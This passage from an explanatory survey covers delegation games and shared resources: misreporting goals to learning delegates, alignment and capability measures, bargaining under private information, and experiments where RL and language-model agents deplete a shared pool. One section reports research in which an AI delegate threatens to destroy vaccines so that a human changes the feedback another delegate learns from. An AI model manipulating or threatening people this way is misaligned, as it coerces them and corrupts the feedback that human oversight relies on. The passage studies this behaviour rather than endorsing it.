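| 2/5, 2/5 (equilibrium) | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.400 | 1/50, 1/50 |
| 5/8, 5/8 (best equal split) | 1/8, 1/8 | 0.250 | 1/32, 1/32 |

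When both farms misreport, each earns 28% less than if both had been honest, and 36% less than the most they could earn together. They could reach that maximum if each overstated its cost as 5/8. But if farm B stated 5/8, farm A would do best by stating 11/32. A's return would then rise from about 0.031 to 0.049, while B's would fall to 0.005.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any two-party game of this kind, total use at the meta-game's equilibrium is at least as high as if both parties were honest. If both still use the pool at that equilibrium, neither earns more than if both were honest. But a party with a large cost advantage can earn more by understating its cost. Suppose farm A's true cost is 0.3 and farm B's is 0.6. If both are honest, A pumps 0.333 and B pumps 0.033. If A instead states a cost of 0.2, its delegate pumps 0.4, B's delegate stops pumping, and A's return rises from 0.111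 to 0.120. Honesty is an equilibrium only if one party would take nothing anyway, or if using the pool costs both parties nothing.

### When misreporting helps both parties

Misreporting to a delegate isn't always harmful. Kolumbus and Nisan also study games where one delegate has an action that is best for it whatever the other does. In an invented example of such a game, farm A draws lightly or heavily from a canal, and farm B decides whether to maintain it. The table lists A's return first.

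| | B maintains the canal | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws lightly** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A draws heavily** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

A always earns one point more by drawing heavily than by drawing lightly, so if A instructs its delegate honestly, the delegate draws heavily. B's delegate then learns that maintaining the canal isn't worthwhile, and A earns 2 points while B earns 1. If A instead tells its delegate that drawing lightly is always better, B's delegate learns to maintain the canal, and both farms earn 3.

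Farm A can try to get more with a subtler misreport that would make its delegate draw lightly only half the time, just often enough to keep B's delegate maintaining the canal. A's return could then approach 3.5. Farm B can respond by overstating its loss from maintaining a canal that A drains, so that its delegate requires lighter use before it will maintain the canal. Kolumbus and Nisan show that when a game of this type has an outcome better for both parties than the one honest reports produce, both can misreport in ways that bring them as close to it as they like, and neither could then gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report.

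In the aquifer example, when one delegate pumps more, the other pumps less, which benefits the first farm. Each farm therefore wants a greedier delegate, but both farms are worse off when both have one. In the canal example, restraint by A's delegate leads B's delegate to do something A values. Whether misreporting helps or harms the parties as a group depends largely on whether greed or restraint draws a useful response from the other side.

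The outcome also depends on what goals the parties can give their delegates. A farm that can change only the stated cost has few options. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that if owners have enough control over managers' goals, the outcome is the same whether the companies compete over quantities or prices. In a simple version of their model, owners have enough control if they can reward managers for a combination of their own company's profit and the rival's.

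Misreports can also cancel each other out. Kolumbus and Nisan give a game that could describe a fishery patrol and a poacher, who each choose between two bays. The patrol gains 2 if it catches the poacher in the richer bay, gains 1 if it catches the poacher in the other, and loses 1 if it picks the wrong bay. The poacher loses 1 if caught, and otherwise gains 3 in the richer bay and 1 in the other.

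| Patrol's stated gain from a catch in the richer bay (truly 2) | Poacher's stated gain there (truly 3) | Patrol's return | Poacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/3 (equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The patrol understates its gain, which makes its delegate visit the richer bay less readily. The poacher's delegate responds by going there half the time instead of 40%, which gives the patrol more valuable catches. But after both parties have adjusted their statements, each gets exactly the return it would have got if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-party, two-action game with directly opposed interests of this kind. They also simulated the honest version with a common learning algorithm. The delegates' choices never settled, but their average behaviour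 over 50,000 rounds was very close to the calculated equilibrium.

### What a party needs to know

In the aquifer example, a farm can choose its best misreport only if it knows how the yield falls with total use, what the other farm has told its delegate, and roughly how that delegate learns. If farm B states a cost of s, farm A's best statement is (2 − s)/4, which is 3/8 when B is honest and 2/5 when B states 2/5. To predict what B will state, A also needs to know B's true cost, which is usually private.

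A rough misreport requires less information. Stating 0.45 instead of 0.5 raises farm A's return if farm B states anything from 0.15 to 0.7. The patrol's choice is harder because it should understate its gain when the poacher states more than 1/3 and overstate it when the poacher states less. A party with poor information could easily misreport in the wrong direction. Fershtman and Judd find that owners distort their managers' goals less when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the companies' costs tend to rise and fall together.

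These gains also depend on the delegates' limitations. Kolumbus and Nisan's delegates react to past play but don't plan how to influence each other, so each party has to do that planning itself when it chooses what to tell its delegate. If farm A's delegate could predict how the other would react, farm A could tell it the truth, and the delegate might decide by itself to pump 1/4.

Learning delegates can also undermine a rule that rewards honesty, such as the second-price auction. In a companion study, Kolumbus and Nisan found that parties can gain by misstating their values to their own learning delegates when the delegates bid repeatedly in these auctions. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, parties instead did best by being honest with their delegates, which then learned how far to lower their bids. These results apply to a class of common learning methods, so an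 organiser would need to know how the delegates learn before choosing an auction.

### Two cars and two routes

Kolumbus and Nisan's delegates pursue exactly the goals that the parties state, but real delegates may misunderstand a goal or pursue it badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, where a delegate doesn't serve its own party, from problems of cooperation, where the delegates don't work well together.

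In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car receives a reward of 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's reward by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers' preferences differ somewhat from their cars' reward functions, and the first passenger would rather see the beach.

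| First car, second car | Cars' rewards | Passengers' returns | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each car gets a higher reward on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5 out of a possible 10. Giving the cars their passengers' exact preferences would make the best outcome an equilibrium, but it wouldn't guarantee that the cars reach it. The first car could also settle on the motorway and the second on the beachfront, because neither passenger would then gain if only their own car changed route.

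Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely a delegate's preferences match those of its party. To calculate it for the cars, they put all the rewards on a common scale from −1 to 1, find the largest difference between car and passenger, and subtract half of it from 1. The first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.
- **Individual capability** is how well a delegate responds to the others. A score of 0.9 means that it gets at least 90% of the way from the worst return available to it to the best.
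- **Collective alignment** is how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another. The two cars score 1/3.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the possible gain from cooperation the delegates achieve. At 0, they may do no better than the worst equilibrium open to them.

In the route example, the cars' total reward is 6 at the equilibrium and at most 8. A collective capability of 0.5 would guarantee them at least 7. Even at exactly 7, the passengers' total could vary widely, because the two cars' interests match their passengers' to different degrees. The passengers' total would be between 7.5 and 9.1 if the first car mostly gave way, but only about 5.5 if the second did.

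### Good delegates with bad results

The two villages that overfished their pond would have done just as badly if each had sent a perfectly aligned and capable delegate. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss in such a game can be close to the maximum. Suppose each party earns 0.95 if both delegates hold back and 0.05 if both grab. A delegate that grabs alone earns 1 for its party and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other delegate does, grabbing earns a delegate's own party 0.05 more than holding back, so both grab in the only equilibrium. This loses 90% of the range between the worst possible return and the ideal.

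Similar goals may not help either. Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma, where two players each name an amount of money up to some limit. Both receive the lower amount, except that whoever named it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. The players' interests are almost the same, since both do well when both amounts are high. But each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest amount allowed. As the number of possible amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the players lose nearly all of the achievable return.

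If the delegates are perfectly capable, individually and collectively, and each is perfectly aligned with its party, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the parties but may not have the highest total return. Delegates that maximise the sum of their own rewards face the same problem with units as a shared agent that adds up the parties' reward functions.

Sourbut and colleagues combine these effects in an upper limit on the parties' average loss, compared with the highest average return they could achieve:

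loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term covers misalignment. Here n is the number of parties, IAᵢ is delegate i's individual alignment, mᵢ measures how widely party i's returns vary, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences.

The expression in square brackets is the delegates' own loss. The delegates' average reward is w* at best, w₀ at their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε at the worst outcome they could settle on given their individual errors. CC is their collective capability. Multiplying by r converts the delegates' units into the parties' units. The last term, R, accounts for differences in this conversion between parties, and is zero if the conversion is the same for everyone.

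Small errors can make w_ε much lower than w₀. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives every delegate its ideal outcome, but slightly imperfect responses can leave all of them close to the worst outcome. In many other games, small errors do little damage.

A second limit applies to the gap between the best achievable outcome and an ideal where every party gets everything it wants. This gap can be large only if the parties' goals conflict. In the reservoir example, the three parties' largest possible gains add up to 46, but no split of 12 units gives a total above 32. The gap comes from the shortage of water, so better delegates can't close it.

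### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games. In one set, where each game had about 10 possible outcomes, they varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 while keeping the other three at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. The parties' average return rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy in such small games. The pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the theoretical limits became looser.

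These experiments are more a check of the mathematics than a prediction of how real delegates behave. The researchers calculated which outcomes were compatible with each level of capability and averaged over them, without training any delegates. The random payoffs also lack the structure of a shared pool, where one party's use consistently leaves less for the others.

Another experiment tested how well the measures could be estimated from samples of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To measure capability, an observer has to know what better or worse choices were available, and delegates with fixed abilities may never make those choices. An observer who only sees delegates working together also can't tell how well each would do alone.

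### Delegates that interfere with each other's learning

A delegate may learn its reward function from what its party says and does instead of starting with a fixed one. This gives other delegates a new way to influence it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a case in which one party's delegate gains by interfering with what another party tells its own delegate.

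In their example, two parties each have a delegate that can make vaccines. A party values each vaccine of type 1 at θ and each of type 2 at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Each party knows its own θ, but the delegates don't. Each party states which type it prefers, and the delegates then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One delegate, M, can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines if the other party states its real preference. The threatened party does best by giving in, which changes the goal that the other delegate learns.

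Ward and colleagues propose that delegates start with a "shared value prior", an assumption that all the parties want similar things. In the vaccine game, the two values of θ would differ by less than 1/18. Suppose M's own party prefers type 1 and the other party honestly says it prefers type 2. One value of θ is then above 1/2 and the other below it, so both must be within 1/18 of 1/2. M's party would value 90 vaccines of type 1 at less than 90 × (1/2 + 1/18) = 50, while it values 50 of each type at exactly 50. M therefore learns from the other party's answer that its own party would prefer the mixture. M would not have learned this if it had used the threat.

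The assumption works only while M is uncertain about what its own party wants. Once M is sure, the other party's honest answers are no longer useful to it, and the incentive to manipulate returns. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and several other weaknesses. M may gain more from influencing the other party than from listening to it. Threats may also reveal information, because how someone responds to a threat is evidence of their preferences. The assumption may also be false, or it may encourage a delegate to interrogate the other party for as much information as possible.

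An informal summary of *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes how manipulation can make a party's behaviour useless as evidence. If a manipulator could make a party behave in any way, and doesn't care which parties it makes behave in which way, an observer can learn nothing about the party's goal by watching it. This is true even if no manipulation happens, as long as the observer can't rule it out. A reader discussing the summary pointed out that the shared value prior may protect only some people in a large group, because a delegate that has watched enough people to learn its own party's goal can manipulate the rest without losing information it needs.

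A limited pool adds another difficulty, because the parties compete for it. In the vaccine game, both parties value every vaccine, whichever delegate makes it, but two farms that value water in the same way may each want it for their own fields. A delegate that assumes the farms are alike could learn about its own farm by listening to the other, but it would still gain by persuading the other farm's delegate to pump less.

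## Competing without knowing the others' goals or the size of the pool

The two farms that shared an aquifer needed facts about each other to calculate their best misreports. Parties and delegates often lack such facts, and economists model that situation as a game of incomplete information. Each party has some private information, called its type, such as how much it gains from a unit of water. The others know only how likely each type is. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every type, such as "take 6 units if the need is urgent and 2 if it isn't". In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy maximizes its expected return, given the others' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

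A competitor may not know the others' goals, the amount left in the pool (hidden stock) or what the others have already taken (hidden use).

### Trading shares when values are private

If the farm owns a unit of water that the town values more, any price between their two values benefits both. But the farm has a reason to overstate what the water is worth to it, and the town has a reason to understate its need. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no bargaining procedure fully solves this problem. Their premises are:

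- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and one buyer wants it.
- Each knows its own value and treats the other's as an independent random number from a known range, in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so either side might have the higher value.
- Both care only about their expected gain, and a dollar is worth the same to them however many they have.

Under these premises, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, neither side ever expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. The proof covers every procedure, including long negotiations, because the revelation principle lets Myerson and Satterthwaite consider only procedures in which both sides honestly report their values.

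In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each party writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12. They trade only if b is at least 1/4 higher than s. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 offers 0.617, while a seller with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

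A gap of size d between the values has probability density 1 − d. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only gaps of at least 1/4 gives 9/64, or 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better without outside money or forced participation. The table compares this procedure with two simpler arrangements.

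| Arrangement | When the parties trade | Expected total gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | Buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed prices | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

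The broker keeps half of the gain in the last row. A platform where delegates trade computing credits could therefore lose much of the benefit of trade if its owner sets the rules for profit. A fixed price is cruder, but each side always does best by answering honestly, because it can only accept or reject the price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

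Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of at least 1/6, as much as all the gains from trade. The missing dollar when the farm bought a unit from the town under VCG was an example of this problem. More skilful delegates can't avoid it by bargaining better, since the theorem already assumes that both sides choose their best strategies.

Changing the premises can help. If the seller's value is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) shows that adding traders reduces the loss from private information for some trading procedures. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops the premise about money and shows that efficient trade is then usually possible if the parties' preferences don't respond too strongly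 to their private information.

Parties that start with similar shares of a pool may also find it easier to trade than parties on a river where one upstream owner holds all the water. Suppose two farms each own half a unit, and their values for a whole unit are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both write down a price per unit, and the farm with the higher price buys the other's half at the average of the two prices. If one farm with value v writes (2/3)v + 1/6, the other does best by using the same formula. When both use it, the farm with the higher value always gets the whole unit, and neither expects to lose by taking part. Neither farm knows whether it will buy or sell, so each has less to gain from pushing its price in one direction. Peter Cramton and colleagues analysed joint ownership in 1987, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and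 Skreta, 2026) extends this line of work to two parties negotiating over two assets.

### When one party knows more

Parties may also differ in what they know about the resources. *A Two-Player Resource-Sharing Game with Asymmetric Information* (Wijewardena and Neely, 2023) models two players, A and B, who each pick one of several resources without seeing the other's choice. Each resource has a random reward. A player who picks a resource alone gets the whole reward, and two players who pick the same one get half each. Both know the probabilities, but a resource's actual reward may be visible to only A, only B, both or neither.

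Suppose delegates A and B are choosing between two computing clusters. Cluster 1 has even odds of being up, when it is worth 2.4, or down, when it is worth 0. Cluster 2 is always worth 1. If neither delegate can check whether cluster 1 is up, one of them takes it, for an average of 1.2, and the other takes cluster 2.

If only B can check whether cluster 1 works, B uses it when it does and cluster 2 otherwise. A expects only 0.6 from cluster 1, because B is there every time it works. A therefore chooses cluster 2, where it expects 0.75 because B is there half the time.

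| Who can check cluster 1 | A's average return | B's average return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2 or 1 | 1 or 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Only B | 0.75 | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.7 |

B gains 0.25 or 0.45 from knowing more, depending on which cluster it would otherwise have taken, and A loses the same amount. Letting A check too raises A's return by 0.1 but lowers B's by 0.6, because both now crowd into whichever cluster is better. (When neither can check, they could also choose at random, which would earn each about 0.82.)

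The result depends on how scarce good alternatives are. If a third cluster were also always worth 1, B could use one reliable cluster when cluster 1 is down and leave the other to A. A would earn 1 and B would earn 1.7, so B's knowledge would raise the total to 2.7.

Wijewardena and Neely also consider a player who wants the highest guaranteed return without assuming anything about the other's aims, such as a radio user who may face a jammer. If neither delegate can check cluster 1, this player should pick it 45% of the time and cluster 2 55% of the time. Cluster 1 is worth more on average, but a hostile rival would do more damage there. When two resources are equally good, this strategy guarantees only three quarters of what each player gets in an equilibrium where they choose different ones.

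### Requests from a pool of unknown size

Not knowing the pool's size creates problems even if everyone knows what the others want. In a common experiment, n people each request an amount from a pool whose size is equally likely to be anywhere from α to β. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

In the Nash equilibrium given in Mantilla (2018), *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, each player requests β/(n + 1) if β is at least (n + 1)/n times α. If β is lower, the pool is less uncertain and the players divide the safe amount, α. The table shows the equilibrium for five players and an average pool of 500, alongside the total request that would be best for the group.

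| Size of the pool | Equilibrium: total request | Chance of success | Expected total | Best for the group: total request | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 156 | 375 | 281 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 139 | 500 | 250 |

A player who asks for one more unit keeps it if the request succeeds, but asking also raises the risk that all five players get nothing.

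Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, tested these three ranges with groups of five over 30 trials. As uncertainty grew, people overestimated the pool, requested more and expected others to request more. The researchers also paid some participants more per point. Those who earned twice as much per point requested about 70% as many points, which partly evened out earnings.

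A later experiment used ranges as narrow as 10 and as wide as 560. The theory predicts that total requests should first fall and then rise as the range widens, but only 31 of 60 participants followed this pattern.

People may request more from a pool of uncertain size because they read a wide range of possible sizes optimistically, or because they stop following a rule of equal shares when they don't know how much there is to share. Experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues, which Mantilla reviews, support the first explanation. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues found that uncertainty increased requests only among people who had scored as competitive or individualistic on a separate test, which fits the second. AI delegates may not share these human participants' optimism. But a delegate that calculates perfectly could still overuse the pool, because the equilibrium in the table already assumes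 correct calculation.

Larger requests aren't always greedy, either. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas* that, in a single round, even the best request for the group can rise with uncertainty. In the table, it rises from 375 to 500 between the last two rows.

Botelho and colleagues therefore gave players future rounds to lose. Groups of six students could play up to ten rounds, but the game ended as soon as a group's total request exceeded the pool. Each group played 30 such games. A group could always reach round ten by keeping its total request in each round no larger than the smallest possible pool.

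| | Pool of 150 to 850 | Pool of 270 to 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe total request per round | 150 | 270 |
| Average total request in round one | 597 | 484 |
| Equilibrium request in round one | 702 | 588 |
| Games that ended in round one | 54.7% | 45.6% |
| Games that reached round ten | 1 of 300 | 7 of 270 |

With the wider range, the safe path would have earned each player 250 tokens per game, compared with an expected 31 at equilibrium. Narrowing the range helped, but not nearly enough to make the groups take the safe path.

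A warning that a shared resource is running low may reduce use only briefly. In an experiment by Joireman and colleagues, people drew water from a reservoir of unknown size. After the organisers announced that it was almost exhausted, people took less for three rounds, then returned to their earlier level when the water didn't run out.

### A collapse point nobody can locate

Some pools collapse suddenly. Suppose an aquifer turns salty unless four farms cut their pumping by a total of 40 units. A farm loses 1 point for each unit it cuts, and every farm loses 20 points if the aquifer turns salty. If each farm cuts 10 units, no farm gains by cutting less, because it would save at most 10 points and lose 20.

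If the required cut is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 units, cutting one unit less raises the risk of collapse by at most 1/40. A farm that does so loses at most half a point on average and gains a whole one. Each farm therefore does best by cutting nothing, even though a total cut of 60 units would take 60 points from the group and prevent a loss of 80. Cooperation becomes stable again only if the range is narrower than 20 units. By contrast, if the farms know the threshold but the damage is equally likely to be 10 or 30 points, their incentives are the same as if it were certain to be 20.

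In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this difference in the laboratory. When people knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made successful cooperation almost certain, even if the damage was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. According to Mantilla, they pledged less than was needed and then contributed less than they had pledged. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line that the theory predicts. So measuring the threshold more accurately may not improve cooperation until the range of possible values is narrow enough, and then it may improve it a lot.

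Groups can fail to reach a known threshold if the danger seems unlikely. Milinski and colleagues had groups contribute towards a known target, with a chance of losing everything if they missed it. Of the ten groups at each risk level, none reached the target when the chance of loss was 10%, one did at 50%, and five did at 90%.

### When parties can't see what others take

*Positional order and group size effects in resource dilemmas with uncertain resources* describes experiments where people make requests in a known order without seeing earlier requests. Earlier players asked for more, and people expected them to, even though in theory the order shouldn't matter because nobody learns anything from it. A shared convention about order can therefore affect use even without monitoring, though it favours whoever goes first.

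People's assumptions about choices they can't see also affect how much they take. In a study by Rutte and colleagues, participants who learned that the person before them hadn't known the pool's size divided the remainder equally with the person after them. If the person before them had known the size, participants were generous when plenty remained and selfish when little did.

Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche (2020), in *On Information Asymmetry in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study two learning agents, only one of which can see the other's actions. This asymmetry stabilises their learning, which often doesn't happen when neither agent can see the other. But the observed agent learns to respond to its rival's behaviour during training, and the rival may behave differently afterwards, so the observed agent's final policy is not the best available.

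### Whether to publish a reward function

If secrecy causes missed trades, the parties could publish their reward functions. In the buyer and seller example, they could then make every worthwhile trade and split the gain evenly. Each would gain 1/12 (about 0.083) on average, compared with 0.070 from sealed prices. Delegates could also avoid clashes, such as when one team needs a cluster's memory and another needs only its processors.

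But a party that publishes alone may lose nearly all of its gain. If the seller knows the buyer's value and can make a final offer, it will ask for slightly less than that value. Every worthwhile trade then goes ahead, but the seller gets almost all of the expected gain of 1/6. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to publish first.

Publishing also helps only if others can check that what a party publishes is true. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem covers procedures that begin with announcements, so unverified statements can't raise the total above 9/64. Inspecting a delegate's code would show which goal it pursues, but a party can deliberately give its delegate a goal different from the party's own. Publishing an aggressive reward function may help such a party, because rivals can then see that its delegate won't back down.

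The case for publishing the size of the pool is stronger, since publishing it doesn't expose anyone's goals. In the five-player request game, knowing the size raises the expected total from 139 or 156 to 500. The two clusters are a counterexample, because both delegates used the shared information and went to the same place. Parties that share such facts may also need a rule for taking turns.

*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tries to get some of the benefits of cooperation by having agents share rewards instead of publishing their reward functions. In its example, a yellow agent and a blue agent compete for a blue coin worth 2 to the blue agent and 1 to the yellow one. If both try to take it, each has a 50% chance, so the expected reward is 1 for the blue agent and 0.5 for the yellow one. If the yellow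 agent holds back and the blue agent gives it half of the reward, both end with 1.

In the general version, agent i chooses a payment sᵢ, which the n − 1 other agents divide equally:

utility of agent i = own reward − sᵢ + (sum of the others' payments) / (n − 1)

Belzner and colleagues simulated two markets with 10, 50 or 100 agents, where too much total production reduced everyone's reward. The total reward rose with the number of agents that could share their rewards with others, and the effect was larger in bigger groups. But agents that never shared earned more than those that did, because they received rewards from others without giving any away.

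These results depend heavily on the set-up. The agents have no memory and act only once after optimisation, so they can't reward past restraint or punish agents that don't pay. Because payments are divided equally, an agent also can't pay only those who hold back. Under the formula, paying always lowers an agent's own utility if the others' choices stay the same, so no agent would pay in a Nash equilibrium. The sharing may therefore come partly from the learning method, which forces agents to keep experimenting. Repeated interactions or payments under a binding contract could produce different results.

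The experiments also don't compare private reward functions with published ones, so they don't show whether disclosure is worthwhile. They suggest that parties can sometimes cooperate without it if they can transfer rewards. But Belzner and colleagues warn that these transfers reveal information. If the blue agent willingly transfers a reward of 1 to get a coin, rivals learn that the coin is worth at least that much to it, and after enough transfers they may be able to work out much of its reward function.

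## What happens to the pool in experiments

In theory, delegates that each look after one party usually take too much from a shared pool. Experiments with AI agents partly support this. Many groups empty the pool but some preserve it, and the result can depend on how fast the pool regrows, how many agents share it, or a few words in their instructions.

### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues had twelve agents gather apples in a simple video game. Each agent saw only the area around it and learned by trial and error to collect more apples for itself. Apples grew back faster where more apples remained nearby. If the agents stripped an area bare, nothing grew there until the game restarted. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, though firing brought no direct reward.

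At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games, they harvested so well that they stripped the whole map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about game 1,500, they used the beam more and more to keep rivals away from apples. Because some agents were always out of play, the apples could recover, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

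An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, so competition caused the depletion. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. The agents therefore preserved the orchard by excluding each other, and inequality was higher on maps where exclusion was easier. All the agents had the same kind of goal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when goals differ.

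In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, which tests whether groups of language-model agents can preserve a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those groups failed. Its own experiment uses newer models and a different pool, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but most of its groups also ran the pool down once it became scarce.

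### An electricity reserve that runs dry

In this game, four agents share an electricity reserve that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each agent needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short. Together, the agents want 11 kWh a night from the reserve. It regrows each day like a fish stock:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/60)

The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. At a growth rate r of 0.611, it regrows by at most 9.17 kWh a day, which is less than the agents want. An agent can respond by switching off some of its own demand, adding some of its daytime surplus to the reserve, or requesting less and buying from the grid. If the agents request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

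Each agent had information on its own needs and the reserve's level, condition and expected regrowth. It had no information on what the others took or when the run would end, and it couldn't communicate with them. The prompt included an instruction to maintain the agent's own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted and a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. All four agents were copies of one model with the same goal.

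Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each combination of model and growth rate ten times, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, half full being the level at which it regrows fastest. A score of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Largest possible regrowth per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
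|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 9.17 kWh, with more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

At the lowest growth rate, 29 of the 30 groups with little reasoning emptied the reserve. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot but made no clear difference to the other two models. Over the first 12 rounds, the GPT groups requested only 4% more than the largest possible regrowth, but even a small excess drains the reserve faster over time, because it regrows more slowly once it is less than half full. By a rough calculation that ignores wear and storage losses, the agents could have kept the reserve half full by each giving up less than 0.5 kWh a night.

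The researchers also calculated what self-interested users would do if they planned ahead. Such users would preserve the pool with a discount factor of 0.95, which values a benefit ten rounds away at 60% of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.90, which values it at 35%, they would drain the pool about as badly as the language models did. The models behaved as if later rounds mattered little, but a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

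The study's main weakness is that its benchmarks assume an endless future, while the runs lasted 24 rounds. Keeping the reserve half full would have meant doing without about 44 kWh in that time. On average, groups that drained it bought between 17 and 40 kWh from the grid, in addition to whatever demand they switched off. Over 24 rounds, draining the reserve may therefore not have been much worse than keeping it half full, and much of the harm would come later. The study also used only one prompt and didn't mix models in a group.

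### Strategies for hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into programs, instead of choosing an action every round. Because a program can play without consulting the model again, the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

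Half of the prompts asked for a strategy described by a word such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and the other half used a word such as "collective" or "altruistic". When the researchers mixed these strategies, the agents in a group had different aims and didn't know each other's, but a unit of the resource was still worth the same to all of them.

In the pool game, n agents share a stock for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent can show restraint and take 1/(2n) of the stock, or take twice as much. If all of them show restraint, half the stock is left and it regrows completely. If none do, the stock is used up and never regrows. For example, if four agents share a full stock of 16 units, the next round starts with 13.5 units if one agent takes the larger amount, 10 if two do and 5.5 if three do. Each program can use the level of the stock and the number of agents that showed restraint in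 earlier rounds, but not their identities.

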